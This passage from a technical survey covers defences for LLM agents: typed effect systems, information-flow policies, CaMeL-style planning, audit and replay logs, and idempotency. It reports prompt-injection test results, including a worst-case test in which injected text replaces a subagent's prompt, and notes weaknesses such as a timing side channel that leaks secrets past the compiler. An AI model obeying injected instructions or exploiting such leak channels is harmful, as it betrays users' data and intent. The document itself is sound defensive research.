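Kolluri and colleagues built a planner, Prudentia, on top of FIDES. The planner sees each tool's policy in the tool's description, and it has to justify opening a variable and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse a variable's contents so that they count as trusted. For example, if an email contains ten tasks that each require a consequential call, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls after the agent opens it unendorsed.

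To compare planners, Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals needed across all successfully completed tasks. They also measured how many tasks each planner completed with at most k approvals per task. They argue that earlier evaluations were unfair to secure agents, because they allowed these agents no approvals while comparing them with unprotected agents that could act without limit. Their baseline agent, Basic, asks before every consequential call. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, the results on AgentDojo were:

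| Planner | Approvals across completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic with information-flow control | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia's approval count is calculated from its reported 2.9-fold reduction compared with Basic. Most of the gain with this model came from information-flow control and hidden variables, not from the new planner. The planner mattered more with o4-mini, where it cut approvals from FIDES's 36.8 to 19.2, a 1.9-fold reduction. Prudentia also completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES, 73.2% compared with 75.7%. Since the count excludes failed tasks, a small part of the reduction may come from tasks that Prudentia did not finish.

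On WASP, a benchmark of browser tasks with injected instructions, Prudentia needed no approvals and blocked every attack. Basic averaged between 1.0 and 3.65 approvals, depending on the model and website. The tasks suit Prudentia unusually well because the agent only has to post a comment or upvote a post, so it never needs to open the untrusted text.

These reductions are not directly comparable with Quasar's. Quasar groups the same calls into fewer prompts, and its baseline includes reads and model queries. Prudentia removes prompts for calls that comply with the policy, from a baseline that already exempts harmless calls. The two methods could be combined by having Quasar batch only the calls that fail Prudentia's check.

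A policy can permit a call that the user does not want. Under the rules of Kolluri and colleagues, the invoice program might not need approval. The model wrote the code before reading any mail, so the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient both come from a trusted context. Unless the policy also required the text of the message to be trusted, the program would send the inflated total of 9,200 euros without asking for approval.

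Like Mell and colleagues, Kolluri and colleagues did not test their prompts on people. They assume that a person would approve the right calls and stop any caused by an injection, and they leave the design of the prompts to future work. Endorsement makes this assumption more important. If the seventh of the ten tasks in a mail came from an attacker, a user who was asked about each call could still stop it, but a user who had skimmed and endorsed the whole mail would get no further prompt.

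## Checking permitted effects by type before a program runs

A permission prompt stops a program when it reaches a call, and earlier calls may already have taken effect by then. A compiler can reject a program before its first call if the program's type states which effects it may have. Haskell's `IO` type has long separated code with effects from code without them, but Haskell compilers normally check programs that people wrote in advance. An agent's program doesn't exist until the model writes it, so the compiler has to check it after the model answers and before the program runs.

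In ELBA, the Haskell library that Zhou and colleagues built, this happens inside the `agent` function:

```haskell
agent :: Defs -> Prompt -> t
```

ELBA sends the model `Defs`, which lists the types and functions that the generated program may use; `Prompt`, which is the request; and `t`, the target type that the program must have. If the program does not have the target type, ELBA sends the compiler's message back to the model, which tries again.

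A target type of `Int`, the type of whole numbers, forbids every effect. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a user asks a public calculator to delete the server's files and then compute a factorial, and the model writes a program that does both. The system command gives the program the type `IO Int` instead of `Int`, so ELBA rejects it. A few Haskell functions hide an effect from the type, but a compiler setting called Safe Haskell excludes them.

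### A type for the invoice program

The invoice program needs some effects, so `Int` is too strict for it, while `IO` would let it do anything. A developer can define a type in between. Here, `InvoiceIO a` describes a program that may use only three operations and that ends with a value of type `a`:

```haskell
listMails :: Int -> InvoiceIO [Mail]
askModel  :: String -> Mail -> InvoiceIO String
sendTotal :: Double -> InvoiceIO ()
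```

The symbol `()` stands for an empty result. `sendTotal` accepts only a number, because the developer's own code contains the accounts department's address and the wording of the message. With `InvoiceIO ()` as the target type, the model could write:

```haskell
do
  mails   <- listMails 4
  answers <- mapM (askModel "Is this an unpaid invoice? Answer yes or no.") mails
  let total = sum [parseAmount m | (m, "yes") <- zip mails answers]
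  sendTotal total
```

The arrow `<-` runs an operation and names its result, and `mapM` repeats the question for each email. The line that computes `total` has no side effects, and the other three lines use only permitted operations, so the program has the type `InvoiceIO ()` and passes the type check.

Now suppose the model also keeps a log of the amounts:

```haskell
do
  mails   <- listMails 4
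  answers <- mapM (askModel "Is this an unpaid invoice? Answer yes or no.") mails
  let parseAndLog m = do
        appendFile "amounts.log" (show (parseAmount m) ++ "\n")
        return (parseAmount m)
  amounts <- mapM parseAndLog [m | (m, "yes") <- zip mails answers]
  sendTotal (sum amounts)
```

`appendFile`, from Haskell's standard library, has an `IO` type, so `parseAndLog`, which calls it, has the type `Mail -> IO Double`. The program uses `parseAndLog` where only `InvoiceIO` steps are allowed, so the compiler reports a type mismatch and rejects the program before `listMails` reads any mail. In the Python version, the same write succeeded without appearing in the supervisor's record.

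The type can be even stricter if the application itself reads the mails, asks the questions and sends the total. The application then needs only a function of type `[(Mail, String)] -> Double` from the model, which cannot send anything even if it computes a wrong number.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar typed call for Scala and shows why it helps to reject a whole program before any of it runs. In its example, an account holds 100, and the model writes a snippet that subtracts 50 and then returns a sentence where the surrounding program needs a whole number. A system that finds such errors only while the code runs would find this one after the balance had changed, and a retry could subtract 50 again. The Scala compiler rejects the snippet before it runs, so the balance stays at 100. In a test on BrowseComp-Plus, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the model's snippets.

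This protection covers only errors that the compiler can find. If a well-typed program updates a calendar and then calls a mail server that is down, the calendar stays changed.

### Rules about the order of effects

`InvoiceIO` has the same weakness as the union rule. It permits both a program that calls `sendTotal` five hundred times and one that sends a total of zero without reading any mail.

*ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a language whose types can also restrict the order of effects. The signature of each tool, agent and workflow lists its permitted effects, and the compiler summarizes the sequences in which they may occur. A developer can then write a rule such as `Approval.request >> Repo.apply`, which requires a request for approval before a change to the repository. The compiler accepts a program if every possible path obeys the rule. If it cannot tell in advance,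 it adds a monitor that tracks calls at run time and blocks any that would break the rule.

ETAS also keeps a write in the summary during a dry run, when a handler intercepts the write and does nothing, so the compiler still reports an error if the write is unapproved. With ordinary effect handlers, intercepting the write removes it from the program's type. An unapproved write would then pass the compiler during testing and become dangerous once somebody removed the handler.

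The ordering rule only requires a program to request approval, and the program has to test the answer separately. By Tan and colleagues' formal definition, the rule also restricts only what comes before the first write, so a program could ask the user one question and then send five hundred emails without breaking it. A possible remedy, which Zhou and colleagues leave to future work, is to add types for authorisations that a program can use only once.

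### Values that only the library can create

Restricting operations isn't enough if their arguments matter too. In Zhou and colleagues' main example, an agent compiles a bibliography in which every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The effect type `BibIO` permits only searching DBLP, fetching an entry and appending an entry to the file. But a model could still append an entry it had made up.

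The function that appends an entry accepts only values of type `Trusted Bib`. The library hides the code that creates these values, so generated programs can get them only from the function that fetches entries from DBLP. A generated program can read, filter and sort trusted entries, but it cannot put its own text into one.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to write a bibliography on a computer science topic. None of the 925 citations in ELBA's files had a wrong author, year or DOI, the identifier of a publication. An ordinary agent that searched the web and wrote the entries itself got 19 of 1,002 wrong and read about 65 times as many tokens. The test did not measure whether the papers suited the topic, which the type cannot guarantee.

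Two related proposals have no measured results. Sen's *LLMEffect*, a student project from June 2026, outlines types that require a program to check a model's output before using it as a database query or a shell command. In *Pel, A Programming Language for Orchestrating AI Agents*, Mohammadi (2025) removes forbidden operations from the language's grammar so that the model cannot generate them. A grammar can rule out network access but cannot easily express a rule about where a value came from.

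### Subagents and the proof

A program that the model writes in one piece cannot adapt to unexpected results. Zhou and colleagues therefore let generated code call `agent` again. For example, a program can search DBLP, put the first result into a new prompt and leave the rest of the work to a subagent. This call is inside a `BibIO` program, so its target type is also `BibIO ()`, and the subagent has the same limits as its parent. The parent can give the subagent a stricter type, but not `IO ()`, because the parent program would then no longer have the type `BibIO ()`.

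In the invoice program, a subagent with the target type `Bool` could replace `askModel`. The subagent could return only `True` or `False`, so an answer of "Yes." could no longer leave an invoice out of the total. A prompt injection in an email might still change the answer, but the subagent would have no operation for sending a message.

Zhou and colleagues prove that adding `agent` to a typed language does not weaken the language's guarantees. Let traces(e) be the sequences of observable tool calls that a program e can make. A guarantee P for the type t then has the form:

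```
for every program e:   if e has type t, then P(traces(e)) holds
```

To show that the guarantee still holds, the proof replaces each call to `agent` with an ordinary function that queries the model, checks the type of the answer and evaluates it. The resulting program contains no special construct, makes the same tool calls and has the same type, so the original guarantee applies. Generated code may contain further calls to `agent`, but each level has a smaller depth limit, so the proof uses induction, starting from depth zero. It assumes that the whole application, including the retry code, is written in the typed language.

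### Capabilities recorded in types

In Scala, any function may have effects, so a target type of `Int` would promise little. TACIT, the system by Odersky and colleagues, instead uses an experimental Scala feature called capture checking, which records in a value's type which capabilities the value can reach. The set of these capabilities is its capture set. If `f` is a capability for writing to a certain file, the compiler gives these two functions different types:

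```scala
(s: String) => s.length       // type: String -> Int
(s: String) => f.write(s)     // type: String ->{f} Unit
```

`Unit` is Scala's type for an empty result. The first function is pure because its capture set is empty. The set `{f}` in the second function's type shows that it can reach `f`. The compiler infers capture sets, which are upper bounds, like effect sets. They are more specific than a label such as {write file}, because `f` is one particular file.

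TACIT runs as an MCP server, so existing agents can use it without modification. The agent submits a snippet of Scala, the compiler checks it, and a library provides the only access to files, commands and the network. To use files, the snippet has to request a folder:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/home/user/project") {
  val readme = access("/home/user/project/README.md")
  println(readme.read())
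}
```

The capability for the folder exists only inside the braces. A snippet can't keep it by returning a function that reads a file later, because that function's type would have the capability in its capture set, and the compiler doesn't allow the block's result to have such a type. The compiler can't always work out a path in advance, so the library checks paths at run time and raises an error if one is outside the folder. Commands and network hosts work the same way, with a list of permitted names for each.

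Some features of ordinary Scala, such as forced conversions between types, can prevent the compiler from tracking a capability. TACIT therefore compiles the agent's code in a safe mode that excludes these features.

Scala's scoping rules decide which capabilities a snippet can use. In LACUNA, Zhao and colleagues rely entirely on these rules for permissions, so generated code may use whatever is visible at the point of the call. A nested call can also use the variables its parent created, whereas ELBA's subagent gets only the text its parent passes on. This gives the nested call more context, but the developer has to be more careful about what is in scope.

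### Local purity and the rejected write

An agent can leak data using only permitted calls. If it is allowed to read a file of passwords and to write a report, a check on each call alone would approve both, even if the report contained the passwords. TACIT prevents this with local purity, meaning the compiler guarantees that a chosen part of the program has no effects, though the rest may have them.

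Files in protected folders arrive in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's code cannot take the text out, and printing the wrapper shows the agent only asterisks. It can compute with the text through a method called `map`:

```scala
trait Classified[T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

`map` applies a function to the hidden content and wraps the result again. The plain arrow in `T -> U` means that the function must be pure. With `secret` as a wrapped text and `report` as a file that the agent may otherwise write to, the compiler treats these two lines differently:

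```scala
secret.map(s => s.length)          // accepted, gives Classified[Int]
secret.map(s => report.write(s))   // rejected
```

For the second line, the compiler infers the type `String ->{report} Unit`, but `map` requires `String -> Unit`, whose capture set is empty. A function can stand in for another only if its capture set is contained in the other's. The set {report} isn't contained in the empty set, so the compiler rejects the snippet. Odersky and colleagues found such attempts in real runs, where the error message named the file and included the words "cannot flow into capture set {}". The agent could still write ordinary text to `report` elsewhere in the same program.

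An agent can also have a secret document summarised. It passes the wrapped text through `chat` to the user's trusted model and gets back a wrapped summary. The user can read the summary on a separate output channel, but the agent's own model never receives it.

### Writing the program before reading the data

ELBA and TACIT both let a model write more code after it has seen some data. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), instead separates planning from reading. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes the whole program before any untrusted text arrives. A quarantined model extracts information from that text but has no tools. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks those origins against a policy when the program calls a tool. CaMeL therefore checks data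 while the program runs, whereas TACIT's compiler checks code beforehand.

The invoice program suits CaMeL because its text is the same whatever the mails contain. A prompt injection in a mail could change an answer and therefore the total, but it could not add a call to the program. A request such as "do what Ana's latest mail asks" suits CaMeL less well because the right program depends on the mail.

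Odersky and colleagues criticise CaMeL because its Python subset doesn't let programs define their own functions. They also object that CaMeL loses the record of a value's origin once the value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. TACIT keeps that text out of the conversation.

The CaMeL paper contains no formal proof. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) give one in *The LLMbda Calculus* for a small language that has model queries and labelled data and can express CaMeL's basic pattern. They prove that information labelled m can affect what someone at level n observes only if the policy allows data to flow from m to n. So if untrusted data may not flow to trusted data, two runs that differ only in untrusted emails must agree on every trusted value.

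Garby and colleagues' proof of the theorem relies on conditions that real agents break, namely that a model always gives the same answer to the same conversation and that all data is in the program from the start. They ignore whether a program finishes, and they did not model CaMeL in full.

### Tests under attack

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets, such as access keys and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections and added 11 tasks in which the user's own request was malicious, for a total of 131 trials per model in each of two settings. The secrets were in the `Classified` wrapper in one setting and in plain text in the other.

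| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No secret in the output, wrapped | 131 of 131 | 131 of 131 |
| No secret in the output, plain text | 129 (98.5%) | 120 (91.6%) |
| Ordinary tasks completed, wrapped | 99.2% | 90.0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, plain text | 83.3% | 88.3% |

The perfect scores are expected if the compiler works, since it should reject code that reveals a wrapped secret. The completion rates are more informative because they show that both models could do useful work with secrets they could not read. Claude Sonnet 4.6's lower rate with plain text may be an artefact, because the model often ran out of turns or time and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

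With plain text instead of the wrapper, safety depended on the model's training. Most leaks came from malicious requests by the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked data in response to 2 of the 11 malicious requests and none of the injections, while MiniMax M2.5 leaked data in response to 8 of the malicious requests.

Odersky and colleagues also ported AgentDojo's four standard task sets to TACIT. Of 1,926 injection trials with two models, one met the benchmark's definition of a successful attack. In that trial, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews that recommended another one, which the policy allowed. These results are weaker evidence about local purity, because the functions for sending messages and money declare no capability in the published interface, and the model's instructions state that effects inside `map` run immediately. The protection seems to come mainly from keeping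 untrusted text away from the agent's model.

Zhou and colleagues used AgentDojo's Slack tasks, which simulate a workplace chat and give 105 combinations of task and injection. All four of their models resisted every attack even without a policy, so the standard test could not show whether the policy helped. They therefore simulated the worst case. Whenever a subagent received injected text, the software replaced its whole prompt with that text, so that the attacker's instructions became its task. Seven runs of the 105 combinations gave 735 trials:

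| Model | Resisted, with policy | Resisted, no policy | Tasks completed, with policy | Tasks completed, no policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 735 | 425 | 351 | 523 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 735 | 460 | 312 | 557 |
| GPT-5.4 | 735 | 621 | 338 | 558 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 735 | 540 | 294 | 494 |

AgentDojo's scoring counted 29 of 2,940 runs as successful attacks because the agent had opened a fixed web address. Zhou and colleagues reviewed the 29 runs by hand and found that none violated their policy.

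The policy in this test relies on both types and run-time checks. It uses LIO, an existing Haskell library for information-flow control. As in FIDES, reading untrusted data lowers the trust level of what follows, and a later attempt to write somewhere that requires more trust causes an error. The types ensure that generated code can reach the chat service only through LIO, but LIO checks the policy at run time. A program that breaks the policy may therefore make several permitted calls before it stops.

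### Useful work lost to strict policies

Under the policy, the four models completed 33% to 44% fewer tasks in the worst-case test. Some legitimate tasks need a consequential action based on untrusted text, and the policy forbids these tasks along with the attacks. The loss is similar when nobody attacks. Of the 21 Slack tasks, the models completed 14 to 18 without the policy and 8 to 10 with it.

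*SPA* (2026), which describes an agent that plans first and then tracks data flow, reports a comparable loss. Completion of AgentDojo tasks fell from 53.0% to 29.0% with data-flow checks. The checks stopped about 53% of the trials, typically because a plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted arguments. Successful attacks fell from four to none in 949 runs. The plan-first design had already stopped nearly all attacks, so the checks added little security in this test.

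Having to write typed code hurts a model's performance much less than having to obey a strict policy. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, Odersky and colleagues compared ordinary tool calls with Scala for three models in two domains. Scala scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. The τ²-bench interfaces contain no wrapped data or declared capabilities, so these scores reflect the effect of writing Scala more than the effect of restrictions. LACUNA completed 76.0% of 392 τ²-bench tasks, about the same as its baseline. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with its usual tools, a difference of five problems.

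Type errors rarely prevented an agent from finishing. In ELBA's AgentDojo runs, the model had to rewrite a program 0.13 times per run on average, and 7 of 2,688 runs failed because it never produced one that passed type checking. On τ²-bench, between 0.3% and 7.9% of TACIT's snippets needed a retry.

In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, with policies on and under one kind of attack, ELBA completed 43 to 52 of 105 tasks, depending on the model, while CaMeL completed 23 to 30. ELBA took about three times as long because it queries the model again as data comes in. The two systems also enforced different policies, so the gap in completed tasks is not due to their designs alone.

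TACIT's results against CaMeL are more mixed than Odersky and colleagues' word "comparable" suggests. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1.4%. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81.4%.

Zhou and colleagues reply that a filter with many false alarms can still be useful if it misses no violation of its policy. If the system asked a person about rejected calls, as Prudentia does, the rejected work would need the user's attention but would not be lost. This would not help an agent that runs overnight without a user.

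### Errors and leaks that pass the check

A well-typed program can still do the wrong thing. If a fraudulent invoice inflates the total to 9,200 euros, `sendTotal` accepts that total like any other number. Odersky and colleagues say they do not aim to prevent such mistakes and regard correctness as separate from safety. The type still limits the damage, since the wrong figure can reach only the accounts department.

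Timing can reveal a secret without any effect that the compiler tracks. A pure function inside `map` could run for a long time if the first bit of an access key is 1 and finish at once if it is 0. Anyone who can measure the delay learns that bit, and repeating this for each bit would reveal a 128-bit key in 128 calls. Odersky and colleagues exclude timing and termination from their guarantees, but they do deal with errors. An error message could carry a secret, so TACIT turns the error into an ordinary value that the program can keep in the wrapper.

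The guarantees also depend on code that the compiler doesn't fully check. A Scala library can mark a module as `@assumeSafe` to use features that safe mode forbids, for example to build a cache whose changes are invisible from outside, but the programmer must make sure that they are invisible. In the Haskell version of the invoice program, a careless developer could write a `sendTotal` that also uploads the mails, and `InvoiceIO` would look the same. Odersky and colleagues point out that proofs exist for the type system underneath capture checking, and that safe mode has no proof yet but could be given one. The check also doesn't cover commands that TACIT starts outside Scala.

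Someone also has to decide what to protect. In the AgentDojo travel tasks, TACIT's interface wraps hotel reviews, which could contain injections, but returns the user's passport and credit card numbers as plain text. That may be reasonable for an agent that books trips, but the compiler would also enforce the opposite choice.

Writing the interfaces takes some work. TACIT's reusable part is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and the interfaces for the airline and retail tasks in τ²-bench are a few hundred lines each. Odersky and colleagues consider this manageable because the interfaces closely follow the tools' existing JSON descriptions, and an agent can draft them for a person to review. But a JSON description lists the types of a tool's arguments and doesn't mark which of its results are secret or untrusted, so the reviewer must add this for each tool.

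## Recording effects for audit and replay

Type checks and permission prompts act before an external call. After a run, someone may want to find out why the accounts department received a wrong total, or to continue a run that a crash interrupted. For both, a log needs to record only the tool, arguments and result of each external call. The rest of the program is pure, so anyone who has the program can recompute the loop and the running total.

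Replay runs the program again and serves the recorded results in place of the external calls. Only the function that makes external calls has to change:

```python
def external_call(tool, args):
    entry = next(log)
    if (tool, args) != (entry.tool, entry.args):
        raise Divergence(entry, tool, args)
    return entry.result
```

During replay, the program uses the recorded results of its effects to continue, and the runtime uses the recorded arguments to detect when the new run departs from the old one. An effect handler can supply the recorded results without changes to the script, as Wang's replay handler does for model queries.

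The log also has to contain everything else that could differ between two runs. If the invoice program put today's date into its message, a replay next week would produce a different message, so the log must record each clock reading. For the same reason, it must record random numbers, new identifiers such as a reference number for the mail, and model answers.

*Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper on failures in groups of cooperating agents, adds scheduling decisions to the list. They matter if, for example, a third agent acts on whichever of two reports arrives first. The order in which answers arrive doesn't affect the result of a Quasar program, so the runtime only has to match each recorded answer to its call.

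In some tools, "replay" means sending the old inputs to a live model, which may produce a different run. *NovaFabric* (2026) distinguishes this re-execution from reconstructing a run from stored records, and claims determinism only for a mode that substitutes stored model responses for live ones.

### The determinism contract

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a runtime built around an append-only log. Software can add entries to the log but cannot change existing ones. Pieces of code called behaviors react to new entries and add their own. The runtime can rebuild the agent's state at any time by processing the log from the beginning.

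This works only if behaviors meet a determinism contract. A behavior must get the time, random numbers and new identifiers from the runtime or the log, not directly. It must do all input and output through the runtime's own functions for tools and models, and it must not depend on global variables that change between activations.

A behavior that queries a model cannot be deterministic on its first run, so ActiveGraph records the model's answer and reuses it during replay. Its contract therefore guarantees that replaying an existing log always produces the same state, but not that a second live run would resemble the first.

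Nothing checks the contract before the program runs, so a behavior that puts the current time into an entry works normally until strict replay. In strict replay, ActiveGraph runs the behaviors again, compares each new entry with the recorded one, and stops with an error at the first difference. The developer learns which entry diverged, but possibly months after writing the faulty code.

Strict replay also misses violations that leave the entries unchanged. The version of `parse_amount` that writes to `amounts.log` returns the same numbers in a replay, so the comparison succeeds even though the function writes its two lines again, leaving four in the file. Quasar prevents this because its internal code is pure.

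ActiveGraph finds a recorded model answer by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole request. The five votes on one difficult mail come from identical requests and so have the same hash, which means a lookup by hash alone cannot distinguish them. *Repair or Resample?* requires both the position in the run and the content of the request to match, which would keep the votes separate.

Nakajima's demonstration researches three companies for an investor, using 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. It produces 671 log entries, and two runs produced byte-identical logs. All its answers come from recordings supplied with the software, so it tests replay but not the recording of live services.

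### An audit of the invoice program

Suppose the accounts department questions the total of 200 euros. The log of that run has six entries, with `Q` for the question to the model:

| Entry | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `list_mails(limit=4)` | The four mails |
| 2 | `ask_model(Q, mail1)` | "yes" |
| 3 | `ask_model(Q, mail2)` | "no" |
| 4 | `ask_model(Q, mail3)` | "yes" |
| 5 | `ask_model(Q, mail4)` | "no" |
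| 6 | `send_mail("accounts", "Unpaid invoices: 200")` | "accepted" |

The auditor first replays the original program. It makes the same six calls, which confirms that the log fits this version of the code. The log doesn't contain the invoice amounts, but the auditor can inspect the variables during the replay and finds 120 for the first mail and 80 for the third. The third mail asks for 1,080 euros, but `parse_amount` read only the digits after the comma.

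The auditor corrects `parse_amount` and replays the run again. The first five calls have the same arguments as before, so the runtime returns the five recorded results without contacting the mailbox or the model. The total is now 1,200, and the sixth call no longer matches its entry:

```
Divergence at entry 6: send_mail
  recorded:  ("accounts", "Unpaid invoices: 200")
  replayed:  ("accounts", "Unpaid invoices: 1200")
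```

The replay stops here and sends no mail. Both replays used the same mails and model answers, so the whole difference comes from the correction.

The outcome depends on what the runtime does with a call that has no matching entry. ActiveGraph also has a permissive mode, which runs such calls live, so the same audit could send the accounts department a second mail. This mode is the default when a developer loads an earlier run. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a list of stored responses isn't enough if the agent asks different questions, and calls for an explicit rule for unmatched calls. If the auditor changed the wording of `Q`, for instance, none of the four recorded answers would apply. The auditor could query the model again, but would get a new sample, not the answer the model would have given on the day.

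An auditor can also change the policy and leave the program unchanged. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a system that re-evaluates old requests under new rules without executing anything, so a company could find out which emails from last month a stricter rule about recipients would have blocked.

Audit and replay both assume that nobody has altered the log. In the runtime that Xu (2026) tested in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, each record includes a fingerprint of the one before it, and a secret key authenticates the whole chain. Changing an old record breaks the chain from that point on. But anyone with the key can rebuild the chain after a change, so the agent's own machine is a poor place to keep the key.

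### Two recording systems with results

A recorder can also work outside the program. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, which places a proxy between the agent and the network. The proxy records every request and response. During a replay, the agent has no network access, and the proxy returns the recorded responses. All 250 replays, across five workloads, reproduced their original runs, and the median time per step fell by 98.3%.

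Replay saves time because a replayed step doesn't wait for a remote service. A proxy intercepts network calls from any Python library, including calls that a programmer forgot to mark as external. But it intercepts only network traffic, so it would miss a write to a local file such as `amounts.log`.

*ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes a coding system that keeps one log for several agents. The agents only propose changes, as JSON objects. A deterministic program validates each proposal, records it and writes the files. It can then rebuild the project's task list from the log and check the stored list against it by comparing their fingerprints.

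The two case studies are a web page with 49 log entries and a medical dashboard with 86. The check succeeded in both, and the program rejected none of the agents' outputs. Both projects concluded successfully according to the abstract, but agents had finished only 31 of the dashboard's 50 tasks at the time of the analysis.

The dashboard's log is about 15 kilobytes, or roughly 175 bytes per entry. That is enough to record which agent claimed or completed a task, but not the text the models wrote. An auditor could therefore use the log to reconstruct the state of the task list, but not to replay the agents' work as in the invoice example.

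### Durable execution

Companies already use replay to keep long business processes running through crashes, a method called durable execution. Temporal, a widely used workflow engine, divides a program much as Quasar does. The workflow code decides what happens next and must be deterministic. Separate functions called activities handle all interaction with the outside world, including database queries and calls to language models. Temporal stores each activity's arguments and results in an event history, and gives workflow code replay-safe versions of the clock and random numbers.

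Suppose the invoice program runs as a workflow and the computer fails after the model's third answer. According to Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK*, the service detects the failure when a time limit expires, by default after 10 seconds, and assigns the work to another machine. That machine runs the workflow code from the first line. When the code requests the list of mails and the first three answers, the engine supplies them from the history. The fourth question has no recorded answer, so that call and the ones after it are made live. Recovery is supposed to continue past the end of the log in this way, unlike the audit, which stopped at the first unmatched call.

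The walkthrough also shows a workflow that breaks the rule. It draws a random number and waits four hours if the number is at least 50. In the first run the number is 84, so the history contains a timer. During the replay the number is 14, so the code skips the timer and requests the next activity. The engine finds a timer in the history where the code requests an activity, so it cannot continue the replay. By default, the engine keeps retrying until someone corrects the code.

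### Between an effect and its log entry

A runtime cannot send an email and write the log entry in one indivisible step, because the mail server and the log are separate systems. If the runtime writes the entry after the call, a crash in between leaves the email unlogged, and recovery sends it again. If it writes the entry first, a crash can leave an entry for an email that was never sent. Dos Santos Filho's paper states the principle of logging before any irreversible effect, but its list of steps puts writing the files before adding the log entries.

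Workflow engines let developers choose whether an interrupted step runs again. Temporal's *Activity Definition* explains that an activity enters the history only when it returns or fails, so the engine repeats an activity that finished just before a crash. A toolkit from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also repeats interrupted steps by default. In its other mode, it records the start of a step before running it, and after an interruption it raises an error instead of repeating the step. Neither mode guarantees that a step takes effect exactly once.

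Trofimov and Novikov describe the three options for a runtime that doesn't know whether a payment went through. It can pay again and risk paying twice, assume success and risk not paying at all, or request a refund for a payment that may never have happened. Databases in a joint transaction use a recovery protocol to determine whether an operation took effect. An outside service usually shares no such protocol with the agent, so the outcome stays unknown until the service provides evidence.

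An idempotency key lets a caller retry a payment without the risk of paying twice. The caller attaches a unique key to the request, and the service stores it with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result and does nothing else. Temporal recommends making the key from the identifiers of the workflow run and the activity, since these stay the same when the engine retries. The service has to enforce the key, so a mail server that ignores it will deliver both emails.

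A key prevents a duplicate but doesn't show whether the first attempt worked. Xu tested this with ten kinds of fault on a simulated ticket system running on one computer. The full runtime marks an action as in progress before starting it, attaches a key, and after a crash checks the target system to see whether the action took place. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, it never repeated an effect, while simpler configurations did so in 117. When Xu turned off this check, there were still no duplicates, but the runtime could not determine whether the action had taken place in any of the 100 trials with a crash after the effect.

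The full runtime handled about a seventh as many actions in the same time as one without safeguards. It also did not mark an action as complete without a stored record, so 75 of 100 trials with a faulty record store remained unresolved. These figures come from a small database that returned accurate results when queried about past actions, which an outside service may not do.

### How often agents repeat a write

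In an ordinary agent, the model often decides whether to retry. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran nine models through 25,930 simulated episodes with services for billing, mail, tickets and similar work. Li injected faults into calls that change state, then checked a hidden record of all effects for duplicates.

In the standard case, where a call took effect but its confirmation was lost, the six strongest models usually checked before retrying and duplicated the effect in only 0.5% of episodes. When the request timed out but was still on its way, they duplicated the effect in 56% of episodes. The rate was 74% when the network delivered a request twice, because the agent received an ordinary success message and had no reason to suspect a problem.

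Li proves that checking the sent folder cannot always prevent duplicate mails when a request arrives late. When a call to send a mail times out, the request may be lost for good or may arrive later. Until it arrives, the agent sees a timeout and then no mail in the sent folder in both cases. An agent that finishes the job when the request is lost has to send the mail again at some point. It will do the same when the request is only delayed, and the recipient gets two mails. If the agent always finishes within time T and the sent folder takes time λ to update, every delay longer than T + λ leads to a duplicate.

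Waiting helps only if the delay has a known limit. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds before checking produced each effect exactly once in 99% of episodes. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour did so in only 84%.

In Li's standard setting, only the billing service and one social network accepted idempotency keys. When Li extended key support to every call that was not already idempotent, the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4% across four models. Nobody told the models to use the keys, but they did so in 98% of episodes with a fault. In the late-request tests, none of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key or made up a new key for the retry.

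Keeping the same idempotency key is harder when the agent rewrites its program. In a code action, the first two calls may succeed before the third fails, and the model then rewrites the whole script. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, examined recorded runs on AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated shopping, mail and payment services. They confirmed from the database that a failed script had already changed something in 145 of 200 sampled cases. The agent's next steps did harm in 30 of the 143 cases they could judge, or an estimated 24.6% across all such cases. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an effect. An idempotency key would not prevent the rest, in which the agent deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

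They then had a small local model continue 17 of the failed runs with a wrapper that required an identifier for each operation. The wrapper did not noticeably reduce the harm, because the model gave the same operation a new identifier after rewriting the code. This was a small test of one model, and Li's stronger models mostly repeated single calls, for which keeping the same identifier is easier.

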